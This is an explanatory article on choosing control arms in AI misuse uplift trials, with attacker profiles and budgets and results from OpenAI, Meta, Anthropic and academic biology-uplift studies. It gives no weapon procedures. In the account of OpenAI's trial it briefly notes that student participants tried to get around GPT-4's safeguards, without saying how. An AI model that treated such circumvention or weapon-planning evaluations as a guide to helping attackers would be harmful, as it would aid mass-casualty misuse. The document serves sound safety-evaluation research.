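# Multi-arm uplift trials: matching control conditions to the resources of a threat actor

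## What an uplift trial compares and why the control matters

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly divide participants into groups, give one group the AI system, set every group the same task and compare the scores. The method comes from medicine, where randomised trials test drugs, and researchers have also applied it to AI in education, programming, law and customer service. In AI safety, companies and governments want to know whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would help somebody mount a cyberattack or acquire a biological weapon. Researchers cannot test this on real attackers, so they use students or other volunteers instead, and they replace the dangerous tasks with safer ones.

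An arm is a group of participants who work under the same access condition. The control arm does not have access to the AI system being tested. Researchers assign participants to arms at random, so reasonably large arms start with similar skill, motivation and prior knowledge, and a large difference in their final scores is evidence that the AI system caused it. The score may be the share of participants who finish a task, the share of questions they answer correctly, or the points graders give a written plan.

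Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated comparison condition. Researchers report it as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice affects how large a result sounds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them, a gain of about 12 percentage points, or somewhat more than a tripling. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which divides the ratio of right to wrong answers in one arm by the same ratio in the other. When the AI helps, the odds ratio is always higher than the plain ratio of accuracies.

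Despite its name, uplift can be zero or negative. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect" as its main label, which doesn't imply that people get better.

### One score, three controls

To answer a misuse question, researchers need to compare results achieved with the AI system under test against what the modelled threat actor would have achieved without it. They cannot observe this counterfactual directly in a trial, so they approximate it with a control arm, in which ordinary people get roughly the resources the actor would have had anyway.

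Measured uplift can depend heavily on the choice of control, as an invented example shows. Suppose participants with the open web and an AI system average 60 points out of 100 on a task, while people working from memory average 15, people with the open web average 40, and people with the web plus paid journals and textbooks average 55. The apparent uplift is 45 points (a ratio of 4.0) against the memory group, 20 points (1.5) against the web group, and 5 points (about 1.1) against the group with journals and textbooks. A company that wanted to warn of the risk could accurately quote the first figure, and a company that wanted to release its model could accurately quote the last.

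Only the 20-point figure isolates the effect of the AI. The people working from memory lacked the web as well as the AI, so the 45 points include whatever the web contributed. The journal readers lacked the AI but had sources that the AI-assisted participants did not, so the 5-point figure compares one resource with another rather than measuring how much a person with journals would gain from adding the AI. Measuring that gain would require another arm with both journals and AI.

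### The usual two-arm design

Most misuse trials compare people using the internet alone with people using the internet and AI. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the usual rationale. It argues that AI's usefulness should be measured against the "most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet. In Anthropic's own planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical weapon. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the other arm also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

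A much larger trial made the same comparison in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and set them five biology tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using LLMs, so that training would not differ between the arms. An independent statistician then assigned 76 people to the internet arm and 77 to the LLM arm. The internet arm could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but firewalls blocked AI tools. The LLM arm had the same resources plus the leading models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025. The staff who scored the samples did not know which arm had produced them. Two arms like these, which have the same resources except that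 one also has the AI system, form a matched pair.

The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Five of the 76 internet participants (6.6%) and four of the 77 LLM participants (5.2%) completed it, a ratio of 0.79 for LLM to internet. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting completion by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that so few completions limit what anyone can learn from the comparison.

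Even with a tighter interval, the trial would have tested only whether adding AI helps a novice who already has open web search. That is a sensible question, but a two-arm trial leaves two related questions unanswered.

A trial that compares an LLM arm only with an internet arm does not directly measure how much the task depends on outside information. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, and noted that all participants, including the internet-only group, did surprisingly well. There are at least two possible explanations: the web may have already supplied what people needed, leaving Claude little to add, or the protocols, which were fairly basic, may have required little outside information. These explanations have different implications for a harder task, and an arm that worked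 from memory would have helped to tell them apart. The larger trial has the same ambiguity. In it, 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded at growing cells in culture, against 68.8% of the LLM arm, and the internet figure was much higher than the team had expected for a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that the web helped, though a survey answer is weak evidence of cause.

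The other open question concerns actors whose resources differ from open web search. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of an answer largely by accident. Novices with LLMs beat the control arm on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, both arms received the key published paper, and the advantage disappeared. The control arm averaged 0.582 and the LLM arm 0.534, a difference that was not statistically meaningful. The researchers suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the LLMs did not have the paper and sometimes refused to help, and the human participants' instructions mistakenly omitted a required section.

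A trial that compares people using an AI system and the open web with people using the open web alone may misjudge how much the system would help an actor who also has specialist journals. If the system mostly repeats what is in the journals, that actor gains less from it than the trial's participants did. If it mostly helps people understand difficult papers, the actor gains more. Neither the trial nor reasoning alone can show which case holds, so even the direction of the error is unknown.

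In some two-arm trials, the arms are not a matched pair because each has a resource the other lacks. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), one arm had ChatGPT and no search engine, and the other had Google with its AI features switched off. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) restricted one arm to the free version of ChatGPT and let the other use anything except LLMs, including textbooks, videos and classmates. This design suits a teacher deciding which tool students should use, but it suits a misuse trial badly because an attacker who gains a chatbot still has the internet.

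### A ladder of access conditions

The remedy is to run more arms, and to grade them so that each adds a known resource.

| Condition | What participants may use | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Memory alone | A starting point |
| Internet-only | The open web, with AI tools blocked | Against closed-book: the effect of open information |
| Literature | The web plus specialist sources, such as paid journals and textbooks | Against internet-only: the effect of specialist information |
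| AI-assisted | The AI system plus the resources of a stated control arm | Against that same control arm: the effect of the AI |

The ladder image fits the first three rows better than the last, because researchers can add AI assistance to any of the other three conditions. "AI-assisted" is therefore ambiguous unless they name which one. For example, in *BLADE* (2026), a classroom experiment, students took quizzes with an AI study tool alone, with the tool plus all course resources, or with the course resources alone. The last two conditions are a matched pair because they differ only in the AI tool. Comparing the first two shows what the course resources add for someone who already has the AI.

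Assigning people to an arm gives them access to a resource, but they may not use it. For the same experiment, *BLADE* reports 48 survey cases in which students had both the tool and the course materials but used neither, and 53 in which they used at least one. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, LLM use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The usual measure of uplift averages over all participants, however much they used the resource. A determined attacker might resemble the heavy users more than the average participant, although in the laboratory trial heavier LLM users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

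Each added arm leaves fewer participants for the others, which makes a given effect harder to detect. Few teams could run every combination of conditions, so most have to choose which controls to include.

### Controls in practice, and how they differ from baselines

Researchers have so far designed uplift trials in very different ways. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held in July and August 2025, with 16 practitioners who had run or were running at least one uplift trial with LLMs. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, of which six dealt mainly with biology and seven examined, at least in part, whether AI could enable worst-case misuse. Fifteen of the 16 studies were randomised trials with at least two arms. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000 participants.

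The interviewees said that controls varied widely. Some studies limited the control arm to basic internet search or tools without AI, while others gave it access to human experts or alternative software. One expert gave the example of trials of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers had autocomplete and other aids before Copilot, so a finding that Copilot helps is always relative to some earlier tool. Paskov and colleagues treat the choice of control as a separate threat to validity. A perfectly randomised trial can still mislead if its control arm does not represent the relevant counterfactual.

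The team approached 53 people, and these figures describe the work of 16 of them, found largely through referrals. Most of the 16 were in the United States. Only one worked at an AI company, so the figures probably under-represent the internal trials that companies use to make release decisions. Three of the 16 studies were never expected to be published, which gives some idea of how much of the field's work goes unpublished.

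Part of the confusion comes from the terms "control" and "baseline", which Paskov and colleagues distinguish but other researchers often use interchangeably. A control is the comparison group within a study, used to identify the effect of the AI. A baseline is a reference point for putting the size of an effect in context across studies or over time. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* calls its control arm "Baseline", and other researchers use the word for a test that participants take before the experiment begins.

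The trial by Zhang and colleagues has both a control arm and an expert baseline. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with LLMs scored 0.277 and novices in the control arm scored 0.051, and the difference is the uplift. Human experts, who could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues, averaged 0.222. This baseline helps readers judge whether 0.277 is a high score, but the 0.055 gap between the experts and the LLM-assisted novices does not measure an effect of AI, because the experts were different people and had a time limit of 15 to 30 minutes a question.

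The appropriate baseline also changes over time. As AI spreads into search engines and office software, a control group without any AI resembles fewer and fewer real people. But updating the baseline can hide cumulative gains, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If each year's trial compared a new model with the previous year's, five successive gains of 10 points would each look modest, and a reader could easily miss the total gain of 50 points.

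The practitioners' main proposal is that researchers should, by explicit convention, describe the technology or way of working that the AI displaces, state both the control and the baseline, and explain how each relates to the decision that the result will inform. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a similar template, in which every claim includes the population, the task, the form of AI access, the size of the change, the counterfactual and the period. In that form, the main laboratory result above would be that, among novices, access to mid-2025 LLMs changed completion of the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the open web without AI, which is the counterfactual needed to interpret the figure.

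Paskov and colleagues also report support for standard bundles of controls and baselines that many studies could share. They mention academic research and professional services, where most people have broadly similar tools. Would-be attackers differ much more, and a bundle that fits a lone amateur with a laptop would misrepresent a funded team with a university library. A misuse trial therefore has to start with a description of the particular actor it is meant to model.

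## Describing the threat actor's resources and choosing the matching control

An actor profile is a written description of the modelled actor's skill, money, time, team, information sources and existing tools. Researchers should write it before they choose any arms. The control arm then receives everything in the profile except the AI system under test, and the AI-assisted arm receives the same things plus the system.

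Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help a laboratory technician who acts alone, has a few thousand dollars and six months, can log in to a university library and already uses a free chatbot. To match this profile, the trial needs participants with laboratory training who work alone, and a control arm with access to the library and the free chatbot. If the control arm had only the open web and no AI tools, the trial would measure uplift for someone with fewer resources. Few volunteers will give up six months, so the company has to shorten the time and report that it did.

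Writing a profile also reveals assumptions that a label such as "internet-only" hides. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the internet arm's resources included public databases, preprint servers and online textbooks. Participants in that arm could read forums and social media but not post, comment or vote on them, and they could not use chatrooms, messaging apps or email. The trial therefore modelled a novice who never asks anyone for help. That fits an attacker who keeps to himself for fear of discovery better than one with friends or online contacts.

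### Skill and resources are separate choices

The threat actor's profile determines who the participants should be and what they may use. Researchers have to recruit for skill, but they can provide or withhold resources. The two are easy to confuse because experts usually have both. If a trial recruits biologists with doctorates and gives them only the open web, it models an expert cut off from libraries and colleagues. If it gives novices access to paid journals, it models someone who can get papers but may not understand them. Both kinds of actor could exist, but researchers should model them only by deliberate choice.

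In the table below, a plain internet control means one person with the open web and no AI tools.

| Actor | Participants to recruit | Matching control | What a plain internet control gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | People with little or no training in the field, working alone | The open web, plus any AI tools the actor already uses | Little, if the actor uses no other AI. Otherwise the control is too weak, and the trial probably overstates what the new system adds. |
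| Trained individual | People with a relevant degree or laboratory experience, working alone | The web, paid journals, textbooks and specialist software, plus existing AI tools | The control is too weak. The trial overstates uplift if the AI mostly repeats the literature, and understates it if the AI mostly helps people apply the literature. |
| Funded team with experts | Teams that include specialists in each part of the task | All of the above, plus colleagues, paid advice and more time | The control lacks people as well as sources. The trial overstates uplift if the AI does work that a colleague would have done, and understates it if a team can check and use the AI's answers better than one person can. |

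A plain internet control will normally understate how well a well-resourced actor would do without AI, but the trial's uplift figure may be either too high or too low for that actor. In the invented example from the previous section, AI added 20 points for people with the open web, and people with journals and textbooks averaged 55 without it. If the people with journals and textbooks would average 62 with AI, their uplift is 7 points, and the trial's figure is far too high for them. If they would average 85, their uplift is 30 points, and the trial's figure is too low.

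The direction of the bias is easier to guess when the missing resource is another AI tool. An older chatbot does much the same job as a newer one, so a control with neither will usually exaggerate what the newer one adds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by comparing a new model, Beam, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Based partly on a human uplift study, it calls Beam's marginal contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Beam could still help a novice much more than a search engine would, because the report's claim is only about what Beam adds to AI that people already have.

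### What carries over from behavioural medicine

Medical researchers have argued about controls for decades. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) gives the consensus of an expert panel that the US National Institutes of Health convened in 2017, although the panel's advice is not official policy. The panel considered treatments such as psychotherapy and programmes to help people stop smoking. In trials of these treatments, as in uplift trials, participants usually know which arm they are in, and researchers can choose from several plausible controls.

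The panel agreed unanimously that the best control is the one that best serves the trial's primary purpose. Researchers should define that purpose, choose the control that fits it, and only then deal with practical barriers. If a barrier rules out the right control and no small change will fix the problem, the panel advises them to reconsider the question, because a more convenient control would not answer it. In a misuse trial, a company that cannot give its control arm the resources of a funded team should narrow its claim to an actor whose resources it can match.

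Freedland and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question. To find out whether a treatment works at all, researchers can compare it with no treatment or a waiting list. To find out how well it works against a real alternative, they should compare it with something patients would otherwise receive. To find out how or why it works, they need a control that closely resembles the treatment but lacks one ingredient. The panel thinks a control suited to one question will rarely suit another.

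A misuse question is nearly always about how AI assistance compares with whatever the actor would otherwise use. An attacker who gains an AI system keeps everything else, so the control that matches the actor's resources differs from the AI-assisted arm only in lacking the AI. In an uplift trial, one comparison can therefore both answer the misuse question and isolate the effect of the AI.

In the panel's smoking example, family doctors have a guideline for helping patients to stop smoking but follow it inconsistently. Researchers testing an additional programme could compare it with what doctors usually do or with care that follows the guideline. Usual care is the more realistic control, but guideline care is more uniform and probably harder to beat. Researchers designing an uplift trial have the same choice between a novice who searches the web in the usual haphazard way and one they have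 taught to search well. The profile should state which novice it describes.

Incentives in misuse testing differ from those in treatment trials. The panel calls the improvement a control produces by itself its "formidability." A researcher who hopes to show that a treatment works has a reason to prefer a weak control, while a company that hopes to release a model has a reason to prefer a formidable one, since it wants to find no uplift. The consequences of error also differ. Freedland and colleagues worry that a formidable control in an early trial can end work on a promising treatment, and that a weak one in a late trial can lead clinics to adopt a useless treatment. In misuse testing, a false reassurance may do far more harm than a false alarm. This is some reason to screen a new model against a plain internet control first, and to run the better-matched trial if the model shows uplift.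 The screen could still miss an AI system that mainly helps people use sources the screen leaves out.

The panel is also wary of adding a second control to a trial. An extra arm costs money, exposes more people to the experiment and can produce patterns of results that are hard to interpret. The panel advises that "answering one question well is better than answering multiple questions poorly". A team interested in several actors should at least decide beforehand which one the trial is mainly about. It should also publish which controls it considered and why it rejected the ones it didn't use.

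### How safety frameworks describe the actor

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. Most of these documents contain only a label for the threat actor, not a profile. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, compares several of them. Amazon's framework refers to a "non-subject matter expert" and OpenAI's to "novice actors". For Anthropic, the comparison cites a 2023 policy that uses undergraduate education as its marker. That policy predates CB-1 and CB-2, Anthropic's current chemical and biological thresholds, so it doesn't show how the company defines the actor now. Google DeepMind's framework describes how well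 resourced the actor is. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST refers to non-experts and, in one place, to a lone actor.

Most of these labels describe skill but not resources, while Google DeepMind's does roughly the reverse. Neither is enough to design a control arm, because a person's training may not indicate their resources, or vice versa. For example, two people with the same undergraduate education may have very different amounts of money, time and help.

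The frameworks also differ on what resources the actor has without the model. Amazon's framework measures uplift beyond public resources. Meta's framework, as quoted by Gupta and colleagues, lists "textbooks, internet, existing AI". An internet-only control with AI tools blocked would fall short of Meta's baseline because it excludes existing AI and perhaps most textbooks.

The Amazon and Nemesys study went further than a label. It turned "non-subject matter expert" into a minimum and a maximum level of education for each type of weapon:

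| Domain | Least education | Most education |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
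| Radiological | One completed college-level course that covered radiation | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in physics or a related field, with relevant coursework |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

A course in anatomy, nutrition or ecology did not qualify anyone for the biological group, but an advanced course taken at secondary school could. The team invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. Staff checked every registrant by hand before assigning those who qualified to a domain. The nuclear scenario had no minimum because it concerned smuggling, for which there is no standard course of study.

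Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because such people could not act on a model's guidance and would face further obstacles at every later stage. They excluded people with more training partly because experts can already plan an attack, so including them would mix their ability with the AI's effect and inflate the result. This second argument is weak, because a randomised trial would put experts in both arms and the comparison would cancel out what they already knew. Experts might even shrink the average effect if they scored near the top of the scale without help. Their better reason is that most frameworks are meant to assess whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. A trial for that purpose should leave experts out, but its result then doesn't measure how much the model would help them.

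The study also set a budget for each imagined attacker. A lone actor had $7,500 in total in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, and a black-market smuggler had $75,000 in the nuclear scenario. Participants received a profile of about a page, based on real cases, that described the attacker's life history, path to radicalisation and motives.

These budgets limited what participants could write into their plans, but not what they could consult. Every control group had a conventional search engine. The smuggler had ten times the lone actor's money and the same sources of information, although $75,000 would buy many journal articles and some professional advice. A profile that includes a budget should also state how much of it the actor could spend on learning, and the control arm should have whatever that sum would buy.

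### Two early trials that varied skill

In early 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported a trial with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional lab experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus its model GPT-4. Everyone answered five written research questions, each on a different stage of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

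On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. On a similar scale for completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. But with about 25 people in each arm, the trial could have detected only very large effects, so the results don't rule out uplift. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it.

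The trial can't show that experts gain more from AI than students do, because the two groups differed in more than expertise. The experts used a special research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert conversations. The students also had more practice with language models, since around half of them used one every day and very few of the experts did. The gap between the experts' 0.88 and the students' 0.25 therefore combines differences in skill, model and practice. OpenAI itself declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

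Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial with two-person teams. Low-skill teams had no formal training, and moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Llama 3 model that could search the web and run code. Specialists scored the plans. Meta found no significant uplift overall, or when it analyzed two model sizes and the chemical and biological scenarios separately. The paper doesn't report the number of teams or the results for each skill level, so readers can't tell how large an effect the trial might have missed or whether one type of team did better than the other.

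The two arms were also not quite matched. Meta had loaded hundreds of relevant scientific papers, chosen by keyword search, into the Llama 3 system, and it describes the control teams as having internet resources only. The AI-assisted teams may therefore have had more literature as well as a model. Any effect of the extra literature should have been to help them, so the absence of a significant effect is somewhat more reassuring. If the trial had found uplift, it would have been impossible to tell how much came from the papers.

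A hacking study in the same paper used 31 experts and 31 novices from Meta's staff. They attempted one challenge with the internet alone, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3. Neither group improved significantly.

All of these studies varied skill and gave every skill level the same internet control. This is a sound way to test whether people with different training benefit differently from a model when they have the same resources, but it gives a poor estimate of uplift for a real expert, because a working biologist would also have journal subscriptions, specialist software and colleagues to consult. OpenAI's 0.88 points are the gain for a biologist working without those resources. To estimate the gain for a biologist who has them, OpenAI would have needed two more arms of experts with those resources, one with GPT-4 and one without.

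### Which actor to model

Researchers disagree about whether a misuse trial should represent the many novices, who need a lot of help, or the few experts, who are much closer to succeeding.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model in which an attacker has to complete a chain of independent steps, and the chance of completing each one rises with the attacker's power. Although weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones, the model predicts that the perpetrator of an attack would probably be powerful when the chain is long. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

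The number of steps a task requires can determine whether weak or powerful actors pose more danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of completing each step, 10 powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once. For a chain of *n* steps, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.3ⁿ among the weak actors and 10 × 0.9ⁿ among the powerful ones. With ten steps, these are about 0.06 and 3.5, so nearly all the danger comes from the powerful actors. With four steps, they are about 81 and 6.6, so most of the danger comes from the weak actors.

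The most likely attacker today may not be the one whose prospects AI changes most. If an AI system raises the powerful actors' chance at each of the ten steps from 90% to 95%, their expected successes rise from 3.5 to 6.0. If the same system raises the weak actors' chance from 30% to 40%, their expected successes rise from 0.06 to about 1, a smaller increase. But if it raises the weak actors' chance to 50%, their expected successes rise to almost 10, and most of the added danger comes from them. The choice of actor therefore depends partly on how much each group gains from AI. Uplift trials are meant to measure that gain, so teams with enough resources have a reason to test more than one skill level.

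The invented figures make every step equally hard, but Sandberg and Nelson's model also covers steps of unequal difficulty. In a reply, Montague (2023) stresses that Sandberg and Nelson recognised that one very hard step could overturn their conclusion. Montague also takes their conclusion to be that weak actors pose most of the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, where this holds only for short chains. The point about hard steps still matters for uplift trials, because if the hardest step needs hands-on experience or scarce equipment, an AI system could help novices with every other step and leave their overall chance of success close to zero.

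The case for modelling poorly resourced actors rests on the view that biological terrorism has been rare mainly because of technological obstacles. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people would be willing to cause a catastrophe if they had the means, and that AI could supply the means. OpenAI gives a more practical reason for testing people working alone, which is that individuals have carried out biological attacks before and can be hard for the authorities to identify.

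Others think this focus has gone too far. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-authored the 2020 model. They complain that work on AI and biology concentrates on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

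The two sides disagree mostly about facts that no uplift trial can supply, such as how many people want to cause mass harm and what has stopped them so far. OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution about the technological explanation. Its staff found that dangerous information was easier to obtain online than they had expected, and concluded that access to laboratories and practical expertise was the more likely bottleneck. If they are right, a trial that tests only whether novices can find information may measure a barrier that matters little. Still, a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public has good reason to start with novices, since they will be most of its users. It should not treat a reassuring result for novices as evidence about funded groups.

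### Where volunteers differ from attackers

Even when a profile is careful, the people who agree to take part may not match it. OpenAI wanted its student group to represent undergraduates, but the participants were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25. The results are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary undergraduates than OpenAI had hoped.

OpenAI admitted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. This screening was sensible for a study about biological threats, but it probably removed some of the people who most resembled the actor. The screening also makes it hard to learn how much uplift depends on language, nationality or willingness to break rules.

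Motivation is harder to reproduce than education. The page of biography in the Amazon and Nemesys study may have helped participants see the task as the attacker would, but it could not make a student as persistent as somebody who had planned an attack for a year. This gap could raise or lower measured uplift. AI may help half-hearted volunteers more than it would help a determined attacker, because it saves them effort, or it may help them less, because the attacker would question the model for weeks and check its answers.

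Time raises a similar problem. OpenAI limited its sessions to five hours for security reasons. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, and the median participant took about three hours, so the limit seems to have mattered little. The volunteers stopped when they thought their answers were good enough, whereas a real attacker would have good reason to keep working. To try to allow for this, Gupta and colleagues told graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months, and that a plan in brief bullet points could still score well if it covered the necessary steps. Missing a crucial step still lowered the score.

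Funded teams are the hardest actors to represent. Meta's pairs were closer to a group than OpenAI's individuals were, but two people who meet for a six-hour exercise have not learned to divide work or trust each other's judgement. A researcher could recruit several specialists and pay them to work together for a few weeks before the trial. Each team would count as one observation, so a trial with 60 experts in teams of four would have only 15 observations to divide among its arms.

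## Setting the rules for each level of access

Before a trial starts, researchers have to turn the actor profile into rules that participants can follow and staff can enforce. The label "internet-only" is not specific enough to settle whether a participant may ask a question on a forum, download a pirated textbook or read the AI summary above a page of search results. Two teams could decide these points differently, both report an internet-only control, and measure different uplift for the same AI system.

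Adjacent arms should differ in only one resource. Suppose an internet-only arm gets four hours and averages 40 points, while a literature arm with paid journals gets six hours and averages 55. The extra 15 points could come from the journals, the additional time or both, and no analysis of the scores can separate the two effects.

What counts as one resource depends on the question the team is asking. The open web contains articles, videos, databases and forums, so comparing a web arm with a memory-only arm shows what they contribute together. To find out what videos contribute, the team would need two arms that differed only in access to video.

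### Closed-book

Closed-book participants may use their memory, the task instructions and something to write on. They may not use the internet, books, notes, phones or AI, or talk to anyone about the task. Staff can enforce this for an afternoon by collecting phones and staying in the room, but not for eight weeks, because people go home and look things up. The condition therefore suits short written tasks.

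Uplift measured against a closed-book control is a poor estimate of risk, because almost no real attacker has to work without references. Anyone able to plan an attack can probably get online, and someone worried about leaving a search history can still read a library book.

The memory-only condition mainly helps with measurement. It shows what participants already knew, which researchers need to know to separate the effect of information from the effect of AI. It can also expose problems with the trial. If supposed novices score 50 out of 100 from memory on a task meant to need specialist knowledge, the questions may be too easy, the instructions may give away answers, or the volunteers may not be novices.

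Hong and colleagues had no closed-book arm in their laboratory trial. Instead, they surveyed participants about their past laboratory experience, and on a 30-point scale the internet arm averaged 4.4 and the LLM arm 5.0. The survey shows that most of the volunteers were inexperienced and that the two arms were similar, but not how well anyone would have done unaided. An easy partial substitute would be to have everyone write down from memory, before the first session, how they would approach each task. This would measure their knowledge but not their practical skill.

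### Internet-only

Hong and colleagues gave reasons for allowing or blocking each kind of site in their internet arm. They allowed encyclopaedias, video sites, suppliers' pages, free courses and open textbooks because a novice could find these in real life. They allowed image search because participants might need to identify unfamiliar equipment, and banned posting and messaging so that participants couldn't get live help from other people.

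Keeping AI out is harder because, although a team can easily block the main chatbots, search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues used firewalls on both the network and the participants' devices to block every AI tool they knew of, including these search summaries. Each layer can block what the other misses. For example, a network firewall does nothing if a laptop connects through somebody's phone. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method. They had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summaries but works only if participants remember to use it every time.

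Neither method removes ordinary web pages written with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, includes advice from people who have run uplift trials. It mentions that one developer described its control as having "2023 level online resources", and points out that parts of the web had already changed a good deal since then. A team could limit searches to pages published before a certain date, but it would also lose recent human writing. The remaining AI text probably matters less than a chatbot would, because a web page can't answer follow-up questions.

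A strict filter also isn't right for every trial. If the profile describes somebody who uses today's search engines as they are, the control should include those engines' AI summaries, and the trial measures what the new system adds to them.

The web may also contain the answers to the test. Zhang and colleagues took some questions from two public benchmarks, and a few participants found them posted in full. The team stopped collecting data early on one benchmark. Participants could find very few of the questions from the other, so the team asked them not to look at the answers. A leak can affect every arm with web access, and it tends to narrow the gap between arms because lower scores have more room to rise. Researchers should search for their own questions online before the trial begins.

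With novices as participants, this condition most resembles the situation of a person acting alone with little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that AI mainly gives such people information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. An internet-only control reasonably matches the information they would have without AI, but a written test would not measure how well they do the physical work.

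### Literature

The literature condition adds whatever specialist sources the profile lists. The rules still block AI, including any assistant built into a journal database.

This condition overlaps with the internet-only condition because much research is free to read. Participants in the internet arm of the trial by Hong and colleagues could use open-access journals, according to a summary by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial. Unauthorised sites such as Sci-Hub also offer free copies of many papers that publishers charge for. If internet-only participants can reach these sites, the two arms may read much the same papers. Blocking the sites would leave those participants with less than a real novice could easily get. The better choice depends on whether the profile describes someone who would know about them.

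Researchers can provide literature through a library login or as a folder of relevant papers. A folder spares participants some of the searching they would have to do with a login, as did the key paper that Zhang and colleagues supplied for one task. A login is more realistic unless the threat actor would have someone to select the papers.

Library logs are the main compliance check. They show whether participants opened the paid sources. If participants in the literature arm never log in, that arm is in effect a second internet-only arm. Staff should also make sure that nobody passes a login or a downloaded paper to the internet-only arm.

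This level of access most closely matches a trained individual with a university or company account. It only partly matches an insider at a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, and access to journals does not give participants that ability.

### AI-assisted

If the control arm has access to paid journals, AI-assisted participants should be able to upload the papers to the AI system. Otherwise the trial tests AI and literature only as separate resources, even though combining them is one of the more likely ways a trained person would use them.

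The rules should also block other AI systems. Hong and colleagues let the LLM arm use any model from three companies but blocked competing products, so that the strength of the help would vary less between participants. Whether to test one model or several is a separate decision.

The models available to participants can change during a long trial. Hong and colleagues ran theirs from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with four days left. The result therefore describes access to whatever these companies offered that summer, not to a particular model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version, which makes the result easier to interpret. A company deciding whether to release one model needs a fixed version, but it is less realistic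 for an actor who would switch to each new model as it came out.

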